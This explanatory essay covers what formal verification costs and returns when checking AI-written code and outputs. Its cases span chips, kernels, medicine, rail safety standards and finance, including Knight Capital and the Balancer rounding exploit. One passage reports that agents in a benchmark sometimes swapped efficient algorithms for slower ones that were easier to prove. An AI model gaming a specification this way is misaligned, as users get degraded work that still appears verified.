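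The chip is only partly verified. In the first version submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from designs checked in Lean. The other 614 came from hardware code that agents wrote. Separate tools checked that later forms of the circuit matched earlier ones, because no general program existed to import such hardware code into Lean. There is no physical chip yet.

Hickey metered the agents' work only for the last 4.86 days, when they produced 28.07 million tokens of output and added 56,951 lines of Lean. The paper reports 376 tokens per line, but those totals give 493. Hickey was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes, or nearly eight hours a day. An earlier count of over 44 hours mistakenly included an agent's keystrokes. The metering began after the agents had proved all the main theorems, so it gives little indication of what those theorems cost to prove, and the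 subscriptions don't show a price per theorem.

The project also tried to measure how much verification adds to the cost of a task. It circulated a ratio internally but withdrew it the same day, after a second run changed the result by a factor of 52. One of the three runs put the overhead between 10 and 100 times, the range that the claim had ruled out. With that much variation, a task budgeted at $1,000 could cost $52,000. The project was right to withdraw the figure, but the paper's main economic claim now has no reliable number to support it.

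The case shows that one person can now complete a project like this in five weeks. It can't show what another team would spend, because Hickey is a formal-methods specialist who built a proof system and, in 1990, published the theorem behind part of the chip. Someone without that background might take much longer, or accept a theorem that doesn't mean what they intended. The case also can't establish that verification saved money, because nobody built the same compiler and chip without proofs for comparison.

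### When old proofs stop passing

A proof can stop passing even when nobody has changed the code. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for copying data securely in memory. Ochem had proved it correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer find one. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and kept postponing it. An AI agent finished it in about an hour with a few hints, then simplified the proofs so that the prover's time limit could be cut from 600 to 120 seconds.

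Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. This is also a single case, and it suited an agent well because everyone knew the code was correct, the old annotations explained why, and the prover identified each step that failed.

Solver-based proofs are especially prone to this problem because solvers search using rules of thumb. Donaldson notes that renaming a variable or reordering some statements can make a proof fail or time out. AWS engineers have seen this happen in production code verified with Dafny, and it has delayed releases of their verified authorization engine. A small rule set like the dosing script is much less likely to have this problem, but a team should still rerun its checks before it updates a solver.

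Proof repairs take longer when the program's behaviour has changed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich timed 25 updates to the xv6 code, and the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code contained an extra check and the specification had to change with it. Repairing the proof for one of the smart contracts took under two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original proof.

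Agents can't always repair proofs, though. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 updates to Python components, with and without the old proofs. Each update had two trials per condition, with three attempts per trial. The model succeeded in 14 of 24 trials with the old proofs and 10 of 24 without them, or seven and five of the 12 updates. The old proofs may have helped only because they contained information about a software library. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), a proof about a program that reclaims unused memory failed because one of its assumptions was no longer true, and choosing a new invariant still took human judgement.

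A team therefore has to decide in advance whether to delay the release until the repair is finished or run the new version without the guarantee.

### How well AI writes verified programs

AI agents can now write some formal proofs for less than $2 each. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested agents on 100 proof tasks from existing Lean projects, including compilers and circuit libraries. The standard coding agents Claude Code and Codex solved 93 to 100 of them, at a total cost of $68 to $157. Between 82 and 89 of the proofs also passed a stricter test that allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Results depended on the agent software as well as the model, and one model that solved 93 tasks in Codex solved only 67 in OpenCode. Lwin didn't run the other 400 tasks in the benchmark.

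Whole programs are harder to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 software projects, each with a written specification, and 90 minutes to write the code and prove it correct. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The remaining specifications often depended on facts about the whole program that the agent never found. Agents sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove. The new code was correct but slower, and a proof won't reveal the slowdown unless the specification covers speed.

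*VerusWeave* (2026) found a similar difference for concurrent programs, in which several parts run at once. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 75% to 85% of isolated gaps in proofs but only 29% to 47% of full modules. Newer models would probably do better on both benchmarks, and agents in the xv6 project finished far larger proofs with months of expert guidance. But $2 per proof is still a poor basis for budgeting a whole program.

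Several companies, including Axiom, Logical Intelligence, Anthropic and OpenAI, want to use Lean to verify ordinary software. Metz reports in The New York Times that the obstacles are that software is messier than mathematics and that someone must first specify how each program should behave. Donaldson adds that real programs contain assembly code, macros and libraries in other languages, all of which a verification tool must handle. He expects AI to make such tools much cheaper to build. He is less hopeful about methods that automatically search all of a system's possible states, because the number of states often grows exponentially with the number of components, and a better language model doesn't reduce that number.

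### What Amazon's figures leave out

In *Prove it part 2*, AWS compares its Automated Reasoning checks with human review for a start-up that handles 100,000 customer interactions a month. Reviewers paid $40 an hour, each checking 50 answers an hour, would cost $80,000 a month. Amazon charges $0.17 per 1,000 text units of 1,000 characters each. At 800 characters per answer, AWS counts 80,000 units, for a monthly bill of $13.60.

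These figures come from the seller, AWS, and compare a computing fee with the full cost of human labour. The $13.60 monthly fee doesn't include writing and reviewing the rules. If that takes 80 hours of expert time at $100 an hour, it costs $8,000, compared with $163 for a year of AWS fees. AWS does mention that the checks add a delay and that rewriting an answer means running the language model again.

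Unapproved answers can cost even more. In the test by An and colleagues, the product approved only 14.9% of correct answers and 1.8% of wrong ones. If 90% of the start-up's answers are correct and the product approves them at the same rates, it would approve about 13,600 a month. Sending the other 86,400 to reviewers at AWS's rate of 80 cents each would cost about $69,000, cutting the saving from almost $80,000 to about $11,000.

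That is a pessimistic case, because nobody had reviewed the rules in that test and the start-up could have a model rewrite many of the answers. After several hours of work on Ryanair's refund policy, the product approved 20 of 44 correct answers. At that rate, the reviewers would cost about $47,000. The comparison also assumes that the start-up was already paying people to review every answer. If it wasn't, the checks are an added expense that has to pay for itself by preventing errors.

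AWS also mentions fines of up to about $2 million a year for breaches of US health-privacy law. This is a maximum, so a team should multiply it by the probability of such a fine and by the share of that risk the checks would remove.

### Three price levels

A schema check, an SMT rule layer and a full proof differ most in who has to build and maintain them. The times given below for schema checks and rule layers are rough estimates, since few teams publish these figures.

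| | Schema or type check | SMT rule layer | Full proof of a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building it | Hours to days | Days to weeks, mostly spent on the rules | Hours of agent time for a small contract, months for a kernel |
| People needed | A developer | A developer and an expert on the rules | Usually a formal-methods specialist |
| Checking one output | Practically free | Often milliseconds, plus the cost of translating any prose | Nothing extra, if the proof covers the program that produces the output |
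| After a change | Minutes to hours | Review and retest the affected rules | Minutes to days, sometimes with an expert |

A rule layer is much cheaper when the output already consists of named fields, such as a dose and a weight, because no language model has to translate the answer. Skipping that translation also removes a source of false rejections. A team that can change the output format should probably do that before it buys a checker for prose.

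### Is specification now the main cost?

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura, argues that specification becomes the core of engineering as AI takes over writing code and proofs. De Moura has a stake in this future, but seL4's figures make his argument plausible. The kernel's main specification took about four person-months and the proof specific to it about 11 person-years, so the specification was 3% of the combined effort. If agents cut the work of the proof by a factor of 100, it would take 1.3 person-months. The specification would still take four, but that would be 75% of the total.

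The xv6 project fits this prediction, since the researchers spent much of their effort on specifications. The smart contracts don't fit it, because the proofs took several times as long as the specifications. However, those hours were mostly agent time, and the specifications could be drafted from existing code. De Moura suggests a similar shortcut for new programs, which is to write a slow version that is obviously correct, then have AI write a fast version and prove the two equivalent. AI can also draft a specification, but the people responsible still have to decide what it should require.

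The falling cost of proof makes little difference to many pipelines that check AI output. A solver already finds the proof for a dosing rule or a leave policy automatically, so the main costs have always been the specification, the translation and the false rejections. Cheaper proof matters most when the AI's output is itself a program, or when a team wants to prove its own checker correct.

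## What do medicine and safety engineering show about when formal checks pay?

Safety engineers usually decide how to check software by following a standard that ties the methods to how much harm a failure could do. They rarely calculate a yearly loss first.

### How safety standards treat proof

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A more dangerous hazard, or one with fewer other protections, needs a higher level. For systems that rarely have to act, SIL 1 corresponds to one failure per 10 to 100 emergencies, and SIL 4 to one per 10,000 to 100,000. The valve in the earlier example fails in about one emergency out of 31, so it would reach only SIL 1.

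The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, recommends formal proof for checking code at SIL 2 and 3 and "highly recommends" it at SIL 4, where a developer who leaves it out has to justify the decision in writing. A guide for assessors from The 61508 Association (2023) describes a similar rise for the requirements specification, with semi-formal methods highly recommended at SIL 3 and formal methods at SIL 4. Testing is still the main way to validate the finished software at every level.

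IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024) warns that software developed with the recommended 2010 methods can still fail while running. It adds guidance on mathematical techniques that can rule out many such failures.

Railways have their own standard, EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). Its predecessors lapsed in Slovakia on 30 October 2026, according to *Railway Applications* (2024), a notice from the country's standards office, ÚNMS SR. EN 50716 recommends formal proof at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. However, a developer at SIL 3 or 4 can use static analysis (examining code without running it) instead, as long as the team also tests the software and measures how much of the code the tests cover. An assessor must accept that combination if the team applied it correctly.

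Aircraft software follows DO-178C, which sorts software into levels by the worst effect of a failure, from catastrophic to none. Its supplement DO-333 lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The analysis must be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not.

| Standard | Formal proof | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 | The main validation method |
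| EN 50716 (2023) | Recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | Mandatory at SIL 3 and 4 |
| DO-178C with DO-333 (2011) | Permitted, never required | Some tests on the real computer always remain |

None of the three requires proof, even where failure could kill hundreds. One likely reason is that a committee can rank dangers in advance but can't know whether a particular project has properties that a tool can prove. Cost was probably another, since proofs were far more expensive when engineers wrote most of these rules.

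The standards are much less settled on AI. EN 50716 lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4, so developers have to justify using them. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026) describes a planned amendment that would clarify this entry, for instance by explaining that it is mainly about the design of safety functions and doesn't strictly apply to support tools. The amendment wouldn't change the requirements, because standards for verifying AI in railways are still at an early stage.

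A developer of a learned safety component can't yet follow an established route to approval. Voting on part of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition sorts AI technology into classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards, while class II needs additional methods. One draft from the British standards body BSI covers class II only in combination with another specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, part of which ISO/IEC still listed as a committee draft in April 2026. Another BSI draft also covers class III, for which no adequate methods are known.

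### A radiotherapy machine and a collision-avoidance system

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam when the settings were unsafe, but the Therac-25 relied on software for this. The hazard was extremely severe, and much of the property is easy to state: the beam must be off whenever the machine's settings differ from the prescription.

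Researchers at the University of Washington, including Pernsteiner, Torlak and Ernst, checked properties like this on a neutron-therapy machine that the university's hospital was using to treat patients. No single tool could handle the software, electronics and moving parts together, so they built specialised checkers for individual components and another tool to show that the components' properties together made the whole machine safe. The researchers found subtle, safety-critical flaws in a version of the control software that the hospital had not yet released.

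This is close to the ideal case for a formal check, since the flaws were found before release and no patient was harmed. The result still depended on accurate descriptions of the hardware. The check also took the prescription as given, so if a doctor prescribed the wrong dose or location, the machine would deliver the treatment as prescribed.

ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its advice comes from large tables whose entries a computer optimised. Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues defined safe advice geometrically. A pilot who follows it must not come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They used a proof assistant for systems that combine software and motion to prove which advice is safe in which positions. They then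 compared the result with a version of the real tables and found cases where the advice conflicted with their theorem.

The proof assumed that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot responds as advised. Cook objected to similar assumptions in drone software, but they matter less here. A proof that covers only straight flight gives little assurance about an aircraft that turns. But if the advice leads to a near miss even when the other aircraft flies straight, it has a fault that arises in an ordinary situation, and engineers can fix it. Simplified assumptions are less of a problem when a team uses a formal check to find faults than when it uses one to declare a system safe.

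### A guard around a learned controller

Proving that a neural network always drives a train safely would be very hard. An easier solution is to put a small, verified program between the network and the brakes.

Suppose a learned controller chooses a train's acceleration once every T seconds, up to a maximum A. The train has speed v and must stop within distance d, and its brakes can slow it by at least b. If the guard lets the controller act for one more cycle, the worst it can do is accelerate fully. The train then covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches speed v + AT, from which it needs (v + AT)²/2b to stop. The guard therefore lets the command through only if

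vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b ≤ d

Otherwise it brakes. At 30 m/s, with T at one second and both A and b at 0.5 m/s², the left side is 960.5 metres. If 1,000 metres remain, the guard leaves the controller unrestricted for another second. If 950 metres remain, the guard applies the brakes, and the train stops after 900 metres.

The proof works by induction. If the train can stop in time at the start of a cycle, it can still do so at the end, because either the guard has accounted for the worst-case acceleration or the train has been braking. The proof holds whatever the network has learned, so the operator can retrain or replace the network without a new proof.

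The guarantee is only that the train won't overrun the stopping point. A guard that kept the train in the station forever would also satisfy it. The operator also has to know the braking rate, b. If ice halves b, a train at 30 m/s needs 1,800 metres to stop, so one that starts braking with 950 metres left overruns by 850 metres. The engineers should therefore choose a pessimistically low value for b, which makes the guard brake earlier and more often. The unnecessary interventions that result are its false rejections.

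CENELEC already recommends a related technique, the "safety bag", at all four levels. A safety bag is an independent monitor that keeps a system from taking unsafe actions. If the monitor is solely responsible for safety, a developer can argue that the network isn't part of the safety function. That should be much easier to defend than a claim that the network itself is safe.

### Doses, interactions and guidelines

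Some AI-written clinical output, like the train, can be checked against a set limit. A prescription has a drug, a dose and a patient's weight, so a program can compare the dose with the limit. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) stores dose limits as strict numerical conditions and drug interactions as a network of links between drugs.

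*MedRule-KG* (2025) shows how simple a drug interaction check can be. The facts might be that drug A blocks a liver enzyme and that this enzyme breaks down drug B. A language model judges whether the combination is safe, and a small program replaces any answer that breaks one of three rules. When rules decide the answer like this, a hospital hardly needs the model's judgment. The model is more useful for extracting the facts from a patient's notes, where the remaining errors would probably be.

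Guidelines are harder because they are written for clinicians, who fill in what the text leaves out. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had Claude Opus 4.5 translate British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into logical rules. One recommends considering an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original and judged most correct.

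Fabricated content was rare. The most common mistake was omitting a detail. Without the word "urgent", for example, a rule would allow a slower scan for a patient who may have cancer. On 20 fictional pancreatic cancer patients, the recommendations had an F1 score of 82.5%. (F1 combines the share of a system's recommendations that are correct with the share of all correct recommendations that it makes.) That score is good enough for a first draft that clinicians correct, but not for a checker that decides alone.

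In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) translated 12 Chinese guidelines into rules. The guidelines cover SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. An expert found 80.1% of 565 rules correct. Over half of the mistakes involved lost context. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) became a rule for people with or without diabetes.

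After correcting the rules, Xie and Du used Z3 to look for contradictions. Only 37 pairs of rules gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients, but 2,442 pairs clashed for patients who met the conditions of both. For example, one rule may recommend a drug to protect the kidneys while another advises against it because of low blood pressure. Each rule makes sense alone, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would probably miss the conflict.

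The automatic version, without the corrections, scored an F1 of 0.861 at detecting conflicts, against 0.298 for GPT-5. The test favours the solver because Xie and Du built it from pairs that their own system had produced, which experts then corrected. GPT-5 is also an old model now. Still, solvers are good at finding overlaps among hundreds of conditions, though a doctor has to decide whether the kidneys or the blood pressure matter more for a particular patient.

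Even a perfect translation checks only whether an answer follows the guideline. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses three sets of test cases for guideline-following systems, and only one, LungCURE, compares the answers with clinicians' decisions. The other two mark an answer as right if it matches the guideline's decision tree. Good doctors sometimes depart from guidelines, so a hospital should treat a failed check as a reason to review the answer.

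### Diagnoses

A solver can check whether a medical report contradicts itself, but not whether the patient has pneumonia. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to chest X-ray reports written by seven AI models. Each report has a "findings" section, which describes the image, and an "impression", which gives the diagnosis. A language model converts the findings into a list of yes-or-no facts. The solver Z3 then checks whether each diagnosis follows from these facts, using rules that GPT-5.2 drafted and clinicians corrected.

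The researchers then deleted every diagnosis that didn't follow and compared the results with labelled X-rays.

| Model, on the CheXpert images | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llava-Mistral-7B | +7.4 points | −3.8 points |
| MedGemma-27B | +0.2 points | −6.0 points |
| Lingshu-7B | +0.3 points | −9.2 points |

Precision is the share of reported diagnoses that are right, and recall is the share of real diagnoses that the report includes. For Lingshu-7B, the filter removed about nine of every 100 real diagnoses and barely raised precision. Singh and colleagues call the loss of recall clinically advantageous because it prevents unnecessary procedures. That seems wrong for a collapsed lung, where a deleted diagnosis could become a silent error. It would be safer to keep the diagnosis and tell the radiologist that the findings don't support it.

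The researchers also report that "soundness", which they define as the share of diagnoses that follow from the findings, rose by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. By that definition, the filter should have raised it to 100%, but no model got above 97.8%. The figures for these images presumably measure something else, such as agreement with the labels.

The check also doesn't compare the report with the X-ray. If a model describes fluid that isn't there and then diagnoses it, the report is consistent and passes. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) addresses this separate problem. The translation could also introduce errors. Experts found none in the 100 translations they inspected, but by the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

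Missing information causes trouble too. Singh and colleagues treat any finding that the report doesn't mention as absent. This matches how radiologists write, but it would be dangerous in a patient's history, where an allergy may go unmentioned only because nobody asked. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a four-valued logic, in which a fact can be established, contradicted, both or unknown. Its system, VerClin, uses this logic to match a patient's case to guidelines, then gives the matching advice to a language model, which writes the answer.

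VerClin scored 50.4 on a set of difficult medical conversations, compared with 45.7 for a system that looked up guideline text without logic and 37.6 for the same model without guidelines or logic. It tied with the lookup system on another test. Fan and colleagues took the guidelines from the benchmark's marking material and refined the system on its failures, so it would probably do worse elsewhere. They also say that nothing checks the final answer, so although the logic makes the answer better informed, a hospital would still need another check before acting on it.

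Rules can also help train a model. Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, trained a small model to respect physiological constraints. It scored 86.4% with a separate rule engine, 21.2 points more than with a standard training method. This improvement does not guarantee that the model's next answer will respect the constraints, and nobody has tested the model on real clinical data.

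Clinical summaries are the hardest of these outputs to check. For AI-written reports, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses symbolic rules to guarantee that the input data are in order and a less certain method to look for invented statements in the text. A hospital that buys such a system should ask which errors the guarantee covers.

### When clinicians ignore the warning

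In 2013, a doctor at a San Francisco hospital meant to give a 16-year-old one 160 mg tablet of an antibiotic. The order form was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software turned the order into 38½ tablets. It warned the doctor and a pharmacist about the overdose, but both dismissed the warning. The boy took the tablets and had a seizure, but survived. Robert Wachter, a physician who reconstructed the case, found that the hospital's pharmacists got alerts on nearly half their orders.

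The dose limit could be encoded and the check worked, but it failed to protect the patient because the staff had learned to click past warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but seeing irrelevant alerts gets people used to ignoring alerts.

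Suppose a hospital checks 100,000 orders a month, of which 100 are dangerous. A checker flags all 100, plus 5% of the harmless ones, or 4,995, so only about one warning in 51 is for a dangerous order. If tired staff dismiss 90% of the warnings at random, about 90 dangerous orders get through. A second checker misses ten of the dangerous orders but flags only 100 harmless ones. If staff read all 190 warnings and act correctly, only the ten missed orders get through. The hospital is therefore much safer with the second checker, even though the first flags every dangerous order.

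Formal rules can help prevent false alarms that come from applying a rule too widely. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 language models on drug rules with a limited scope. One rule reduces the dose of the painkiller tramadol for older adults whose kidney function is below 30 mL/min. The models were better at applying such rules than at withdrawing them, and often kept a warning after noting that its condition was absent. A program that compares the patient's value with the threshold would drop the tramadol warning whenever the value is 30 or above.

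Other false alarms come from correct but unimportant rules. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) had an AI system call for action only when a problem was current, documented, fixable and a substantial risk to the patient. This excluded theoretical interactions that don't matter at the patient's doses. An interaction is easy to encode, but "substantial risk" isn't, so a hospital that encodes everything it can will produce many warnings its doctors consider pointless. It would do better to block only the few combinations that are nearly always dangerous and record the rest without interrupting anyone.

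### What regulators accept

Regulators of AI medical devices rely mostly on tests. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to show how well a device performs on data separate from its training data, including for relevant groups of patients. A manufacturer can also get certain changes authorised in advance by submitting a plan that specifies the changes and how it will test them.

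The FDA doesn't require formal proof for any of this. For infusion pumps, its 2014 guidance recommends a safety assurance case, a structured argument that the device is safe, with evidence for each step. A proof that the pump never exceeds its maximum rate would fit well into such an argument, but the manufacturer would still need evidence about sensors, alarms and the people who use the pump. A team that adopts formal methods for a medical device should therefore expect to keep testing it too, at least for now.

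### When severity and encodability disagree

The worst accidents with radiation beams, trains and drug pumps violate properties that can each be written in one line. The severity of the accidents and the ease of encoding these properties both favour a formal check. The main doubts are whether the measurements are right and whether the machine matches its description.

In AI-written medicine, the errors that are easiest to check formally are often not the ones that cost the most. Suppose a hospital has 100 silent errors a year. Sixty are excessive doses that cost $5,000 each on average, and 40 are missed diagnoses that cost $200,000 each. A dose check could catch 60% of the errors, but those errors account for only $300,000 of the $8.3 million loss, or 3.6%. If the average excessive dose cost $500,000 instead, the same check would cover about 79% of the loss. The share of errors that a formal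 check can catch is therefore misleading unless a team weights it by cost.

The dose check may still be worth buying in the first case, since $300,000 could easily exceed its price. But the hospital might then treat its AI system as verified and cut back on the doctors who review diagnoses. If that raised the number of missed diagnoses from 40 to 42, the extra $400,000 would more than cancel the benefit.

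## What does finance show about when formal checks pay?

In the hospital example, the value of a dose check depended on guesses about what an overdose or a missed diagnosis costs. Financial losses take less guesswork because they are already in money. Many financial rules are also arithmetic, so a machine can check whether they are met. Catching an error beforehand is more valuable when a transaction can't be undone, as is true of some in finance. A bank can usually correct a wrong entry in its own books, but it may have no way to cancel a trade with a stranger or recover a payment made on a blockchain.

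### Financial rules a machine can decide

In a typical rule from AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks*, a trade needs additional approval if it exceeds $1 million and the client isn't rated tier 1. An exposure limit, such as holding at most $50 million of one company's bonds, is just as easy to state, as is conservation of funds, meaning a transfer neither creates nor destroys money.

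Eligibility rules can also be encoded, but they come in long lists that are easy to mistranslate. In one of AWS's examples, its product turns a car insurer's manual into logic. One resulting rule makes a driver an acceptable risk "if and only if" they have at most two violations. But the manual also rejects new customers with three or more accidents. Taken literally, the rule accepts a new customer with five accidents and no violations. If another rule rejects that customer, the two rules contradict each other. The product still gave the right verdict in AWS's test, but AWS attributes that verdict to the vehicle's number of wheels, which the manual also restricts. This rule needed editing, and AWS strongly recommends that people edit the generated rules.

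AWS also acknowledges that automated reasoning can't predict events, handle ambiguity or make subjective decisions. That excludes much of what a bank might want from AI. A solver can check that a revenue forecast's regional figures add up to its total, but not that customers will buy the product. A bank can require that a recommended fund's risk rating stays within the client's agreed limit, but the fund could still be unsuitable for a client who needs the money next year to buy a house.

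Fraud is difficult to catch with formal checks because criminals try to satisfy the rules. If a caller tricks a customer into sending their savings to a fraudulent account, the password is right, the balance is sufficient and the customer has approved the payment. A bank can encode warning signs, such as a large payment to a new payee, but these are proxies for fraud, and many honest payments show them too.

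### Formal rules inside a prompt

*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) tested whether formal rules improve an AI agent's answers to questions about company accounts. The system finds 15 passages in the companies' filings and keeps the three most relevant. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 then answers the question using a calculator, Python and web search.

VERAFI's formal part is a set of more than 80 rules generated by AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, such as the rule that return on assets equals net income divided by average total assets. The system adds these rules to the agent's prompt, with an instruction to verify its own calculations against them. No solver checks the answer, so the "verified" in VERAFI's name is misleading. According to the paper, the prompt contains both the formal and the English version of each rule, but the printed prompt and algorithm include only the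 English one.

| System | Factually correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Passages, agent and tools | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| Passages, agent, tools and rules | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The paper highlights an 81% relative improvement from the first row to the last. The agent and its tools account for 38 of the 42.3 percentage points gained, and the rules account for the other 4.3, about a tenth.

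Even that tenth is doubtful. The questions covered just four companies, and the paper doesn't state the number of questions. Its recall and hit rate, which measure how often the system found the right passages, are always multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 questions. One question would then be worth 4.8 points, more than the whole gain from the rules. The two agents' prompts also differed in ways besides the rules, such as an instruction to be concise, and an AI judge marked the answers.

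A real check of the return-on-assets rule would be easy to build, because a program only has to redo the division. Suppose a company earned $120 million on average assets of $2 billion, a return of 6%. The program would reject an answer of 8%. But if the agent mistakenly used the previous year's income of $150 million, its answer of 7.5% would pass because the division is correct. A team would also need to check that each number came from the right line and year of the filing.

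### Knight Capital's missing limit

The US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of faulty automated trading. No AI was involved, but the case shows how much money a simple limit can save. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the cause.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The firm had stopped using a router feature called Power Peg but left its code in place. In 2005, it moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already bought or sold, and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, and on the eighth server that setting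 still activated it. Because the counter had been moved, that server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled.

Knight had received 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned them into 4 million trades, which left Knight with $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly.

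The missing property fits on one line. For each customer order,

shares already traded + shares in open orders ≤ shares the customer ordered

If a customer wants 1,000 shares and Knight has bought 600 and has open orders for the other 400, the router must not send another order. All three numbers are known before the router sends an order, so an ordinary program can compare them. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

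A limit on total exposure would also have worked. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within about a second. If losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

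A proof about the new software would not have prevented the loss. That software worked correctly on all seven servers that had it, and the fault was in old code that was never supposed to run. A check on outgoing orders works whichever code produced them, as long as every order has to pass through it. A formal method could help ensure this, since a type system can make it impossible for the router to send an unchecked order.

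### Balancer: true proofs that missed the flaw

Smart contracts on a blockchain seem ideal for formal verification. A contract's rules are mostly arithmetic, it can hold hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone can attack it. Companies sell proofs that contracts have particular properties, and when a contract fails, security firms usually publish an analysis.

Balancer is an exchange made up of such contracts. Some users deposit tokens (digital assets) in a pool and receive share tokens that represent part of it, while others swap one kind of token for another. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained $128.64 million in under 30 minutes, according to *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025). BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the loss at over $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

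The flaw was in how the contract rounded numbers. When a user asked for tokens, the contract converted the amount into a common unit and rounded down before calculating the price. Suppose each token is worth 1.2 units and a user asks for four. They are worth 4.8 units, but the contract charges for 4, so the pool loses a sixth of their value. On an order for four billion tokens, rounding costs the pool at most one unit, a negligible amount.

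The attackers therefore had to make the pool tiny. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that Balancer let users temporarily owe share tokens during a series of swaps. The attackers used borrowed share tokens to withdraw most of the pool's assets, then made swaps so small that rounding mattered. This lowered the calculated value of the pool and the price of its share tokens. They could then buy back the share tokens they owed at the lower price and keep the difference.

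Certora, which sells formal verification, had reviewed these pools in 2022 and proved two main properties:

- Users' share tokens never add up to more than the total supply.
- Nobody can create new share tokens without adding assets to the pool.

Neither property limits how much a swap can cost the pool. Suppose a pool has 100 share tokens and $1,000 of assets, and a faulty swap pays out $100 of those assets for $50. The pool now has $950 of assets and still 100 share tokens, so both properties hold, but the value of each share token has fallen from $10 to $9.50.

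Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the flaw. One is that swapping a token for another and back never returns more than the user started with. The other is that no user's action lowers the value of a share token. Both could have been written in 2022, since neither refers to rounding or this particular attack. They only require that users can't take value out of the pool for nothing, which its owners already wanted.

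There had been warnings too. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that the firm found the same rounding problem in another type of Balancer pool in October 2021. It couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the problem, so it rated the severity "undetermined" and recommended thorough testing. In September 2022, it reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but the math library with the flaw was out of scope. The developers had also noted in a code comment that the rounding didn't always go in the right direction, but that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal".

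It is less clear whether Certora's prover could have decided the stronger properties in 2022. Certora had made the proofs manageable by replacing the pool's complicated mathematics with a simpler description, which could hide small rounding errors. Balancer's next version didn't have the flaw but was still too complex for a full proof. Certora proved the swap-and-return property for simplified pools and added tests for calculations the prover couldn't handle.

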